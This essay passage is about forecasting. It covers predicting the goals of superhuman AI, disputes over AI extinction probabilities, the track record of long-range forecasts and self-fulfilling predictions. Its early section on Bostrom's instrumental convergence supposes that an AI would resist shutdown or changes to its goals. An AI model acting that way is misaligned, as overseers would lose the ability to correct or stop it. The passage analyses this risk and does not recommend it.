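The chess reply therefore supports a forecast of the outcome only when we know what a capable mind is aiming at and no equally capable mind opposes it.

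Some things remain predictable however clever the mind is. In noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play, a superhuman player can do no better than draw against someone who plays correctly. Cleverness also cannot remove every kind of unpredictability. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks on the table. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom is then a couple of centimetres, about as wide as a disk, so nobody can predict the ball's path any further. But a skilled player can still keep the ball in play by reacting to each bounce, so forecasters should not assume that a superhuman mind has no control over things it cannot predict.

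### Three ways to predict what a cleverer mind will want

The chess reply works only if the goal is known, and intelligence alone does not reveal it. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A very capable machine might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom still gives three grounds for predicting what such a machine would do.

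The first basis for prediction is the machine's design. If its makers can give it a lasting goal, people who know what the makers want can predict what the machine will pursue. This fails if the makers get the goal wrong or if the goal changes later. The forecaster also may not know who will build the machine. Bostrom warns that his argument does not imply that giving a machine a goal that respects human interests would be easy in practice.

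A machine might also inherit human motives, for instance if engineers copied a person's brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. A forecaster could then start from what that person wanted. But copying the brain, or later making the copy cleverer, might damage those motives. Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown for thousands of years could have with the person it once was. It is also unclear how far a machine that learns from human writing inherits human motives, since it can learn to describe a motive without having it.

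Bostrom's remaining ground for prediction doesn't require knowing an agent's final goal. Some subgoals help with almost any goal, so a capable agent will probably pursue them. Bostrom calls this "instrumental convergence". For example, an agent that wants something in the future has a reason to survive so that it can help bring it about. It also has a reason to stop anyone changing its final goals, since it would then stop working towards its present ones. Arbital gives an example of reasoning in the same way from evidence. People who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

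These subgoals have exceptions. A machine whose only aim is to deliver a message by noon has no reason to preserve itself after that. A program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive. Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent would change its own final goals. For example, it might make keeping promises a final goal, and let others verify the change, so that they would trust it enough to make a deal.

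Even when the reasoning holds, it yields only a rough forecast. A machine with the subgoal of getting more money might trade, persuade or steal, and knowing the subgoal does not tell us which. The grounds can also conflict. Suppose engineers design a machine to let people switch it off. The first ground is a reason to expect that it will allow this, while the third is a reason to expect resistance if the design has failed. The forecast therefore depends on how likely the design is to have worked, and Bostrom's argument does not give a probability for that.

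### Probabilities without a basis

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can give a sound probability for the worst outcomes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast must be able to justify that forecast to them. They do not object to such forecasts in research or private decisions.

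They consider three ways to justify such a forecast. A forecaster can count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but no past event closely resembles human extinction caused by AI. She can also calculate from a trusted model, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but no comparable model covers technology and politics. Otherwise she must rely on judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, was 0.38%, and few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

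Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not enough to decide which forecaster to believe, because errors about rare events barely change a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the first had the better Brier score.

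That figure depends heavily on assuming that the two forecast different events, because most of the trillion forecasts are needed to average out differences in luck. If both forecast the same events, much of that luck cancels, and about 80,000 forecasts would be enough, including some 800 about events with a chance below 1%. That is still a lot, but it is achievable enough that they overstate the case when they call such errors "empirically undetectable". Their better argument is that skill may not transfer, since forecasting rare floods well does not show that someone can forecast the behaviour of superhuman machines.

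They also suspect that estimates are too high. The logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that some forecasting sites use, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% before an event that happens. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the upper end of her range, but she does best by reporting the average. If she thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be the true chance, the average is 0.505%. That is about half the higher figure and fifty times the lower one, but it is an honest report of what she believes. Their worry about who makes these forecasts is harder to answer, since people who already fear AI may be more likely to take up the subject.

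Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events are useful and can inform policy. One reason to agree is that governments cannot avoid judging the risk, because a government that does nothing is acting as though the risk is too small to justify the cost of doing something. Suppose one precaution is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, and a costlier one only if it is above 2%. Both medians from the tournament are high enough to justify the cheaper precaution, but only one is high enough to justify the costlier one. Even with rough numbers, a government can tell which policies depend on the disagreement. Both groups could still be badly wrong, so the costlier policy would need a better justification.

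### The case for slower change

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use those products, each of which takes time. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to reorganise their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, with people remaining in control.

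Narayanan and Kapoor also question how much cleverer than people a mind could usefully be. Machines left people far behind at chess, but they think few real tasks are like that. Much of the error in election forecasts, for example, comes from chance, and they argue that trained forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. If so, a superhuman mind would gain less from its cleverness than the chess example suggests. But even if people are near the limit at forecasting elections, they may not be near it at designing drugs or weapons.

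The two essays are in some tension, because the first finds no past cases similar enough to yield a probability of catastrophe, while the second uses past technologies to forecast slow change. The second essay's forecast is better supported for AI that firms have to buy, test and learn to use, since those steps slowed earlier technologies. It is weaker for machines that could do the testing and reorganising themselves, because earlier technologies such as electric motors could not.

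Narayanan and Kapoor have since stressed that "normal" does not mean predictable, because ordinary technologies also have unforeseen social effects. In a joint statement with the AI 2027 team in late 2025, they accepted that AI able to do nearly everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still doubt that it will arrive soon. The dispute is therefore partly about which kind of world to forecast, and an unsure forecaster can assign a probability to each.

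### What to state and what to leave blank

Suppose a regulator asks a forecaster for the chance of a nationwide blackout in 2045, when machines cleverer than any engineer may be running the electricity grid. She thinks there is a 60% chance that people will still be running it (the figures here are invented). If they are, she can use the record of past blackouts to estimate the chance of one at 5%.

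She puts another 28% on machines running the grid with a goal that engineers have specified and tested, under which a blackout counts as failure. She cannot say how the machines will prevent blackouts, and should not try. But she can expect them to do it better than people, so she puts the chance of a blackout in this case at 1%.

In the remaining 12%, machines run the grid and nobody knows what they are aiming at. She has no good basis for a number here, so she leaves it blank, which means that the chance of a blackout could be anything from 0 to 100%. Her overall answer then lies between

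(0.60 × 0.05) + (0.28 × 0.01) + (0.12 × 0) ≈ 3.3%

and

(0.60 × 0.05) + (0.28 × 0.01) + (0.12 × 1) ≈ 15.3%.

If the regulator insists on a single figure, she can fill the blank with a guess. A guess of 30% gives an overall chance of about 6.9%, and she should tell the regulator that 3.6 percentage points of that come from the guess. The 60%, 28% and 12% are judgements too, and Narayanan and Kapoor would ask what they are based on. She can show how much they matter by changing them. If she moves 18 points from the first case to the last, the range becomes about 2% to 32%.

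Even in the last case, she can infer that machines that run on electricity would have a reason to keep some power stations running, whatever else they wanted, though not necessarily to keep supplying homes.

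## Setting confidence from the record of long-range forecasts

A forecaster can use how often similar forecasts have come true to decide how confident to be. If six in ten did, she needs a good reason to claim much more than 60% confidence.

The Brier score shows what it costs to ignore this. Suppose she makes many claims at 90% and only 60% of them come true. Each claim that comes true scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each one that fails scores 0.9² = 0.81. Her expected score is

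(0.6 × 0.01) + (0.4 × 0.81) = 0.33.

If she had said 60% each time, it would have been

(0.6 × 0.16) + (0.4 × 0.36) = 0.24.

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Her knowledge could have improved on that by 0.01, but her overconfidence made her score 0.09 worse. The penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the true rate, so small errors add little to it. Saying 70% would have given her 0.25, the same as saying 50%. She doesn't need to know the past success rate exactly, but she does need to know whether it is nearer 60% or 90%.

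### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, reviewed past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One, from 1964, was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether that came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but checkers found two sources that gave different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

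Most of the forecasters also gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether they were overconfident. Someone whose predictions come true half the time was overconfident if she gave each of them 90%, but not if she gave each 50%. We can't infer these numbers from words such as "likely", because people use them for very different degrees of confidence.

A high success rate means little unless it is compared with a baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time or a simple extension of the trend. Anyone can achieve a high rate by making easy predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years.

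Muehlhauser had three further complaints. Few forecasters had much reason to be accurate, since nobody seems to have planned to check their work. When one method did beat another, the studies could rarely show why. And a funder's forecasts about its own grants may differ so much from those in a study that the study's results don't apply to them.

These problems bias the record in different directions. Vague wording lets a generous grader find hits, while forecasters with weak incentives may have done worse than they could have. A warning that people heeded may also count as a miss. Muehlhauser's review therefore gives reason to distrust both sceptics' lists of famous blunders and enthusiasts' lists of famous successes, but it isn't evidence that long-range forecasting fails.

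### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with scientific and industrial experience rate all hundred on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade.

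About 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges gave good ratings to the forecasts that businesses would use computers everywhere and that satellites would broadcast directly to homes. They gave the worst ratings to the forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than 50%. Albright asks whether Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, made computing more predictable. It may have, since a forecaster in 1967 could extend that trend. But the hundred forecasts covered nine fields, or about eleven each, so some fields would look better than others by luck. The computing forecasts may also have been easier. A forecaster today has some reason to be more confident about a technology with a long, steady trend, but one list is not enough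 to justify 80% confidence.

Kahn and Wiener did not put a probability on each item, so Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, tried to work out how confident they had been. Kahn and Wiener wrote that one could find a responsible opinion arguing a "great likelihood" for each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen, or that they thought 90 to 95 of them had a good chance, perhaps between 65% and 90%.

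Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because Kahn and Wiener next listed 25 "less likely" possibilities and described them as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every item on the main list was likelier than every item on the second, each of the hundred must have had a probability above 83%.

That inference relies heavily on a loosely written passage, but Kahn and Wiener look overconfident even at 83%. With 45% of the claims coming true, saying 83% each time gives an expected Brier score of 0.39, and saying 90% gives 0.45. Saying 50% would have given them a much better score of 0.25.

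### Two verdicts on futurists

In 2022, two writers assessed the records of well-known futurists and came to opposite conclusions. One was Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, who had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics had replied that nobody can predict such things. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* was his answer, based on a study he had commissioned from the firm Arb Research. For the study, he chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

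Arb searched about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein and scored the predictions it found. Of the unambiguous predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, about 44% of Asimov's were right, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's. Counting the ambiguous ones as misses lowers these figures to 35%, 40% and 28%. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to read documents, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

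Dan Luu, a software engineer, reviewed the futurists on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found none with a good record. Luu judged 10% of Patrick Dixon's predictions correct, 7% of Ray Kurzweil's and 3% of Michio Kaku's. Several others had been too vague to score or had written mostly about dates still to come.

Kurzweil's measured success rate depends heavily on who grades him and which predictions they choose. An article that Luu quotes puts his accuracy at 86%, but Luu checked the list of predictions it cited and got 7%. Karnofsky cites two assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. About half of those for 2009 came true at least roughly, but only a little over a quarter of those for 2019 did. A success rate also depends on how bold the predictions are. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for very conservative predictions and for betting against other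 people's rash ones.

Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can make surprising predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right. He thinks a success rate of 40–50% is good enough to take forecasts about AI seriously. Luu wanted to know which forecasting methods work, so he could judge new forecasts by how they were made. He found that poor forecasters tended to apply one big idea to every subject and rarely examined their past mistakes.

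Luu's examples include Kurzweil's 2001 claim that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would be gaining more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual annual gain at the time at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, so it is weak evidence of how long people in rich countries will live.

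Each argument has a weak point. Luu contrasts the futurists with people who knew their subjects deeply, such as the early leaders of Microsoft, but he admits he picked these people from memory because they had done well. Karnofsky avoided that problem, but his verdict of "fine" rests on his own impression of how hard the predictions were. He also argues that today's forecasts about AI deserve more trust than Asimov's because people have put far more work into them. That is plausible, but *The Year 2000* drew on five years of work at an institute with dozens of staff, and its success rate was about the same as Asimov's.

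The disagreement matters less for setting a level of confidence than it first appears. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, and neither assessment would justify 90% confidence in a bold claim about what will happen several decades from now.

### Forecasts of up to 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking precise questions and collecting numerical probabilities. His best-known study, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), mostly covered forecasts one to five years ahead. Experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, or a simple rule based on how often such events had happened before. Muehlhauser found that expert accuracy dropped less than he had expected, since people sometimes cite the study as showing that it falls to the level of chance after five years.

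A few of Tetlock's questions covered longer periods, and researchers could score them by 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly declare that it had nuclear weapons, with a test explosion as evidence, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. The researchers chose things that change slowly, and left out countries such as Iceland that nobody expected to build a bomb.

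Fifteen of the 47 forecasters specialised in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group specialised in border disputes. These are the average Brier scores:

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Always saying 0% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Always stating the actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
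| **Borders** | | | |
| Always saying 0% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Always stating the actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The "actual frequency" is the share of cases in which the event happened, which nobody could have known beforehand. Forecasters who beat that rule must have been able to tell the likelier cases from the others. The nuclear specialists did this well in their 25-year forecasts, giving an average of 72% to the cases in which a country declared nuclear weapons and 9% to the rest. Non-specialists gave averages of 52% and 13%.

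Specialists in borders had no such advantage. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, suggests that nuclear proliferation is so technical that even a well-informed outsider will miss important facts. Borders change for more varied and local reasons, so knowing one dispute well may not help much with another.

Accuracy also declined at different speeds across topics. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023), a reply to commentators, measures accuracy as the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 50%. Nuclear specialists' scores fell only from 98% at five years to 97% at 25 years, while scores for forecasts about borders fell from about 86% to 75%. There is therefore no standard amount of confidence to subtract for each extra year.

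The study also gives a rough idea of how much to trust a forecaster who says something will probably happen. When nuclear specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, it happened 77% of the time, compared with 55% for non-specialists. On borders, the figures were 76% for specialists and 73% for the rest. These percentages are less precise than they look, because only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, account for all the nuclear events. Tetlock and colleagues report that the specialists gave Iran a 52% chance on average, and they think expertise would have added almost nothing if every country had been as hard to judge.

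The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. Nearly two-thirds of their answers were 0%. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the success they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Their results show that some forecasts 25 years ahead can beat simple rules, but not that most can.

One of their findings is useful even to someone with no record to consult. People often fail to raise a probability enough when the period gets longer. If the chance of an event in one period is f, and each period is independent of the others, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

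1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance in the next five years, and expects the risk to stay the same, should give it 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% over 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or higher gave a lower 25-year probability than this formula implied. A forecaster who says 20% instead should be able to explain why the risk will fall.

### Too much change and too little

A list of predicted innovations such as Kahn and Wiener's makes forecasters look as though they always expect too much change. It includes only what Kahn and Wiener thought would happen, so scoring it counts the innovations that failed to arrive but not the ones they left out.

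*Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes errors in both directions. Its author read old technology forecasts and histories of invention, and came away thinking that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become technically possible. Futurists did better on that point, but they often expected new technology too soon and were poor at foreseeing its long-term effects on society. These are impressions rather than a count, but Tetlock's forecasters also erred in both directions, overestimating the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years by about six percentage points and underestimating border changes by about three.

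Forecasts about AI have also predicted too little change. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI higher than superforecasters did. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the tournament also asked about nearer events.

One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2035 among superforecasters. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, about five years earlier than the experts' median and ten years earlier than the superforecasters'.

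This is a reason to give the superforecasters' reputation less weight on questions about AI. They earned it in an earlier tournament where, as Muehlhauser notes, most forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. But we can't conclude from one contest that the experts are right about extinction, because someone can correctly predict how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about its effects on the world.

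These errors also mean that a forecaster cannot correct overconfidence just by predicting less change. Suppose she is 80% sure that some technology will arrive between 2040 and 2050. If ranges like hers have contained the right answer only half the time, she should widen this one at both ends. Moving the whole range to a later decade would help only if her earlier ranges had mostly been too early.

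### From a success rate to a probability

Suppose a client asks whether most of the vegetables a country eats will come from indoor farms in 30 years. The closest record is of bold claims about technology outside computing, made several decades ahead. In *The Year 2000*, forecasts in each field outside computing were right at most 50% of the time, and the science-fiction writers were right about 30% to 50% of the time. The forecaster might start with a probability of 40%.

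That is only a starting point. Those success rates come from predictions that somebody thought worth making, so the forecaster should start lower if the client wrote the question without believing the prediction in it. She can then adjust for what she knows about this case, such as the price of electricity and how fast indoor farming has grown.

The choice of comparison group can matter more than any later adjustment. Of the cases that Tetlock and his colleagues examined, about 12% led to a declared nuclear power within 25 years. If they had included all of the world's roughly 200 countries, three new nuclear powers would have made up about 1.5% of the total. A country with an active weapons programme belongs with the cases they examined, while Fiji belongs in the wider group. For many countries the choice is less clear, and the forecaster should calculate the probability from each group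 and see how much the results differ.

Small records need special care. In the strictest category that Arb used for Asimov, with difficult predictions about technology and definite dates, he was right five times out of six. That is 83%, but six predictions are too few to show that his next one has an 83% chance. A simple correction, due to Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

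(5 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 75%.

With 50 successes out of 60, the same correction gives 82%, because the imaginary cases matter less as the record grows. The rule assumes that every success rate was equally likely before the record began. It also can't correct for choosing the category with the best record, and Asimov's success rate across all his predictions was only 44%.

The forecaster can also ask other people. Tetlock and colleagues found that the average of several forecasts was more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it, and that averaging helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. Averaging works when people's errors differ, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. It does not help when everyone makes the same mistake, and nearly everyone may mistakenly assume that the next 30 years will resemble the last 30.

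### When the record comes from calmer times

Any success rate depends on the period it covers. Tetlock's team asked its questions about borders only in 1997, after the Soviet Union had broken up. The scores therefore leave out the largest set of border changes of the previous decade. Including those changes might have made the same forecasters look much worse.

In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out in that time, the specialists' average Brier score over the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the 0.73 for everyone else. Because a single war would have reversed the ranking, years without one are weak evidence about which of the two small probabilities was better.

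The same paper extends the trend in its scores beyond 25 years. On that projection, forecasts about borders stay better than always answering 50% for a little over 50 years, and those of the nuclear specialists for more than a century. The projection assumes that whatever made nuclear weapons predictable between 1988 and 2022 will continue. A radical change could end that predictability, for instance by making such weapons easy to build or pointless to own.

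Discarding the record for that reason would be a mistake, though. Tetlock and colleagues argue that giving it no weight amounts to being certain that a break has destroyed its value. Sceptics worry more that the record will make people feel they know what they cannot know. A forecaster can account for both points by assigning a separate probability to a break.

Suppose she has to forecast whether a particular disputed border will change in the next 25 years. About 23% of the borders and possible breakaways in Tetlock's study did change. She thinks there is a 30% chance of an upheaval large enough to make that figure useless, and guesses that the border would then have a 60% chance of changing. Her forecast is

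(0.7 × 0.23) + (0.3 × 0.60) ≈ 34%.

The 30% and the 60% are invented, and in practice both would be judgements based on little evidence. If she has no idea what an upheaval would do to the border, the answer could be anything from 16% to 46%. The record still rules out 5%, unless she knows something that makes this border much safer than the others.

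## Estimating whether publication will change the outcome

A forecaster who gives a disputed border a 34% chance of changing is assuming that neither government will react to the number. If one of them reads it and sends more troops, the chance may no longer be 34%. Before she publishes, she needs to estimate at least one value of the reaction function, R(34%), which is the chance that the border will change once people have heard "34%".

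### Five questions to ask before publishing

Forecasts nearly always affect outcomes by changing what people do. The forecaster can trace the effect by asking:

1. Who will hear the forecast?
2. Which of them will believe it, and what will they take it to mean?
3. Which of the believers can do anything about it in time?
4. Will they push the outcome towards the forecast or away from it?
5. How strongly will they push, compared with everything else that affects the outcome?

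Suppose a water company puts the chance of a hosepipe ban in August at 70%, and wants to know what will happen if it announces this in May (the figures are invented). About 40% of households will hear the forecast, half of those will believe it, and a quarter of the believers will cut their water use by 10%. Household demand will then fall by

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 10% = 0.5%.

If each 1% cut in demand lowers the chance of a ban by six percentage points, the announcement would lower it by about three points, to 67%. The company can publish without worrying much about how households will respond.

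Most forecasts change nothing, or too little to notice, because the effect is a product of several fractions, and a single fraction near zero brings the whole product near zero. An unknown blogger may correctly predict a currency crisis without affecting it because nobody believes her. Even if everyone believes an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, nobody can stop the eclipse.

The exceptions often involve one powerful reader. Suppose a factory uses 10% of the district's water and could halve that by recycling. This would cut total demand by 5% and the chance of a ban by another 30 points, to 37%. If the company thinks there is a 60% chance that the factory will do it, then

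R(70%) = (0.6 × 37%) + (0.4 × 67%) = 49%.

The company would have missed this if it had considered only the average customer. It also needs to consider timing. If the recycling equipment takes two months to install, an announcement in May could prevent the ban, but one in late July would come too late. The company should also check whether an announcement could increase water use, because some gardeners may soak their lawns while they still can.

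A forecast for 2050 leaves far more time to act, but it won't necessarily have a larger effect on the outcome. Most readers will have forgotten it by then, and some of the people who could act on it are still at school.

People may not hear a forecast even when the forecaster sends it directly to them. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reviews field experiments in which researchers told people that an election was close. Turnout rose among the people they reached by telephone. Postcards had no detectable effect, but the researchers could not tell whether anyone had read them.

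### What counts as a reflexive forecast

Philosophers define reflexive forecasts in different ways, and their definitions direct a forecaster's attention to different steps. Roger Buck, who gave the wheat example, set four conditions in 1963, which Harel quotes:

- The forecast would have been true instead of false, or false instead of true, if its status as public or private had been different.
- Its actual status was necessary for the people involved to hold the beliefs that affected their actions.
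- People believed the forecast and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
- Something about its publication or the consequences was abnormal, or at least unexpected by someone concerned.

The last condition doesn't help someone decide whether to publish. A central bank may know exactly how firms will respond to its inflation forecast. If the response surprises nobody, the forecast isn't reflexive by Buck's definition, but the bank still has to allow for the response.

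George Romanos's broader 1973 definition drops the conditions about belief and surprise, and concerns only the effect of how someone words or spreads the prediction. The choice of outlet therefore matters, since the same forecast may have no effect in a journal but a large one on television.

Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, objects to Romanos's requirement that publication be sufficient for the result, because this excludes almost any forecast that depends on chance. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes among decided voters, and ten others will each toss a coin to choose. Jones can win only if all ten coins favour him, a 1 in 1,024 chance. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him. Jones now leads by nine, so Smith can win only if all ten coins favour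 him.

The announcement has raised Jones's chance of winning from about 0.1% to 99.9% but has not guaranteed his victory, so it is not reflexive under a definition that requires a guarantee. Kopec therefore distinguishes two kinds of reflexive prediction. A prediction is strongly reflexive if publishing it is enough to switch it from true to false or from false to true, and weakly reflexive if publishing it is enough to change the probability of the event. The term "weakly" can be misleading, because the change in probability can be as large as it is for Jones.

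Harel restores the requirement that people believe the forecast, and applies his definition to the theory behind it. A theory is self-defeating for a group of people if:

- it gave a true forecast of something at one time and a false forecast of the same thing later;
- the group believed the later forecast;
- that belief explains why they reacted as they did;
- their reaction was enough to make the forecast false.

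Harel compares a theory's forecasts from before and after people learn of them. If the theory is self-fulfilling, the earlier forecast was false and the later one true. A self-defeating theory shows the reverse. Suppose an economist's model predicted wheat prices correctly while only he saw the results, then failed once growers began to read and believe them. Harel prefers this comparison because nobody can observe what would have happened if a public forecast had stayed private. It helps someone with a long series of forecasts, but is of little use for a forecast of radical change, which may be the first of its kind. Even in the wheat market, something else may have changed between the two forecasts.

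How a forecaster should adjust a forecast can depend on whether people's belief in it affects the outcome. Harel's scholar, whose own article added to the number he was predicting, can simply add one to his forecast. The wheat economist cannot correct his forecast as easily, because growers react to whatever number he publishes.

Harel requires that people believe the forecast, which is too strict a condition for deciding whether to publish. Someone who thinks a flood warning has only a 20% chance of being right may still move her furniture upstairs. Kopec's weak version suits the publication decision better, because applying it only requires estimating how much the probability of the outcome will change.

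Kopec's measure still needs adjusting when the forecast is of an amount. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe 2018) discusses experiments from 1981 that tested the prediction that people would contribute nothing to a shared fund. Most groups contributed an average of 40–60% of their money, but economics graduate students only about 20%. Researchers disagree about whether studying economics makes people more selfish or selfish people choose economics. Suppose, as Lowe does, that hearing the prediction lowered contributions from 50% to 20%. The prediction of exactly 0% would still be very unlikely to come true, so Kopec's measure would show hardly any effect. A forecaster who predicts an amount should therefore estimate how far publication will move the amount, as well as whether it will make the forecast exactly right.

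### Election forecasts and turnout

Elections provide some of the best evidence on the size of a forecast's effect, because researchers can show different forecasts to people at random. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes first tested how people interpret a forecast. They showed 4,151 members of a survey panel a projection for an imaginary US Senate race. Some saw their preferred candidate's likely share of the vote, some saw the candidate's chance of winning, and some saw both.

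With the polling error that the researchers assumed, a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote had an 87% chance of winning. People who saw "55%" expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while people who saw "87%" expected 64.6%, even though both figures came from the same polls. About 9% of those who saw only the chance of winning estimated the vote share at almost the same number, which suggests that they had confused the two.

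When the researchers asked how likely the candidate was to win, people who had seen "87%" answered 69.9% on average. A forecaster who assumes that her audience will believe exactly what she publishes may therefore mispredict their reaction, even if she knows how people act on their beliefs.

The second study measured behaviour in an online game, in which 1,171 people each played five rounds as members of one of two teams. Voting for their own team cost $1. They gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a projected vote share and a chance of winning, both of which the researchers had chosen at random.

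People voted less when the chance of winning was further from 50%. A chance 20 points from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 5.1, and a chance 40 points away lowered it by 6.9 points. The projected vote share had no detectable effect, but it was never more than ten points from 50%, and its estimated effect per point was nearly as large as that of the chance of winning, though much less certain. Probabilities may discourage voters mainly because they move much further from 50% than vote shares do.

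The game leaves out much of what makes people vote, such as a sense of duty, and makes the cost of voting unusually clear. When the researchers asked people in the first study whether they would vote in the imaginary race, about 93% said yes whichever forecast they had seen. But saying yes takes no effort, so this isn't strong evidence against an effect either. Westwood and colleagues also ran two smaller versions of the first study, with 275 and 178 people. The results did not depend on whether the race was for the House, the Senate or the presidency, but neither study repeated the voting game.

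Evidence from real elections also suggests that people are less likely to vote when the outcome seems settled. In surveys from 1952 to 2016, Americans who expected one candidate to win "by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than those who expected a close race. Westwood and colleagues also cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of mainland exit polls. An exit poll leaves much less doubt than a forecast made weeks earlier, so forecasts probably have a smaller effect.

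A forecast that lowers turnout can change who wins only if it keeps a larger share of the leader's supporters at home than of her rival's. Suppose 5.05 million people plan to vote for the leading candidate and 4.95 million for her rival. If the forecast keeps 3% of each group at home, she still wins by 97,000 votes. If it keeps 3% of her supporters at home but only 1% of her rival's, she gets 4,898,500 votes and loses by 2,000.

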